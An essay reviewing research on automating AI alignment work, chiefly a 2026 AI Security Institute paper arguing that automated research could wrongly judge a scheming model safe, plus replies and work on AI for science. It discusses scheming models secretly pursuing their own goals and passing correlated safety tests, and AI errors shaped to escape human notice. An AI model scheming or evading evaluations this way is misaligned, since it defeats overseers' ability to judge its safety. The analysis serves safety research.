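Alignment researchers ultimately want to know whether a more capable AI is safe to release. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could give a convincing but wrong answer, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to sabotage it. The paper's main concern is *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues a goal of its own.

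A drug company can try a drug on a few dozen volunteers before millions of people take it. The equivalent test for scheming would be to put a very capable AI where it could do serious harm and see whether it does. Researchers have to rely on proxies instead, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Experts may disagree about what these proxies imply, and they may all be wrong. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but here a company might release a dangerous AI before anyone noticed the error.

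Combining many pieces of evidence is also harder than it looks, because they may share errors. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being a schemer and then passes ten tests. An honest model always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming drops to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, a scheming model that passes one may pass them all, in which case the chance drops only to 33%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written studies to share more of their errors than human ones, because copies of the same model have the same training.

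Errors in AI research may also be harder to spot. An AI that learns from human approval will mostly make mistakes that people don't notice. It may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. The paper argues that these mistakes could happen but doesn't estimate how often they would.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* replies that only the final goal of alignment research is unusually hard to check. Judging whether a paper is technically correct, whether a tool does its job and whether others build on the work is no harder than in other fields. Developers also can't train an AI on whether its ideas cure Alzheimer's disease, because finding out takes too long. They will need ways to teach good research judgement for other fields, and according to the essay, the same methods should help with safety.

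This is a good reply to the claim that alignment research is uniquely hard to automate. Kirgis and colleagues' results support the reply, since their agents also lacked judgement in ordinary AI research. But it doesn't address the worry about release. Doctors eventually find out whether a drug works, and a trial limits how many people a bad one can hurt. The essay accepts that the problem may be more severe for AI safety than for other fields, and that progress on capabilities could speed up more than progress on safety if AI gets better only at tasks with a clear score.

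Proxies can still be useful if researchers know how well they predict the outcome. Scannell and Bosley found this predictive power so valuable in drug research. Bad intentions are often explicit in the written reasoning of today's models, so researchers can see which tests catch them. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but doubt that the same tests will work on AI that is more capable than people. One of their proposals is to try out methods for checking AI answers on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. If a method helps the non-experts judge the answers correctly, it may also help experts judge work that is beyond them.

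### Finding the right problem

Checking matters less if researchers are working on the wrong problem. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call solving a well-specified problem the "easy problem" of science and coming up with the problem the "hard problem". AlphaFold2 solved an easy problem in this sense, because people had already specified its inputs, its outputs and how to measure its errors.

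A program called STAHLp worked out the role of oxygen from two statements about mercury. Its designers had picked those statements from many conflicting observations and had let the program treat a gas as a chemical ingredient. In the 1770s, most chemists in continental Europe did not believe that air took part in reactions. Antoine Lavoisier had to change that belief before anyone could pose the problem in the form that STAHLp solved.

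Battleday and Gershman wrote in 2024 that the hard problem was beyond existing algorithms, and the evidence since then is mixed. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study proposed reasonable hypotheses but couldn't rethink the problem when those failed. Chen and colleagues found that starting their agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference, which suggests people's guidance may already be unnecessary for some work. But people had already done the hard part by choosing the ten failures and the tests.

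*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within hours, but they found that experts in a subject got much better results than other users. In one case AlphaEvolve found far better constructions once they told it how good a construction could be.

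Some alignment researchers argue that people can't usefully automate a step of research until they understand it well. A thermometer is more useful than touch because people discovered that a single number, temperature, predicts which of two objects will warm the other. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure of whether a model is scheming. Chen and colleagues point out that agents that work by raising a score have no score to raise when a failure has no test.
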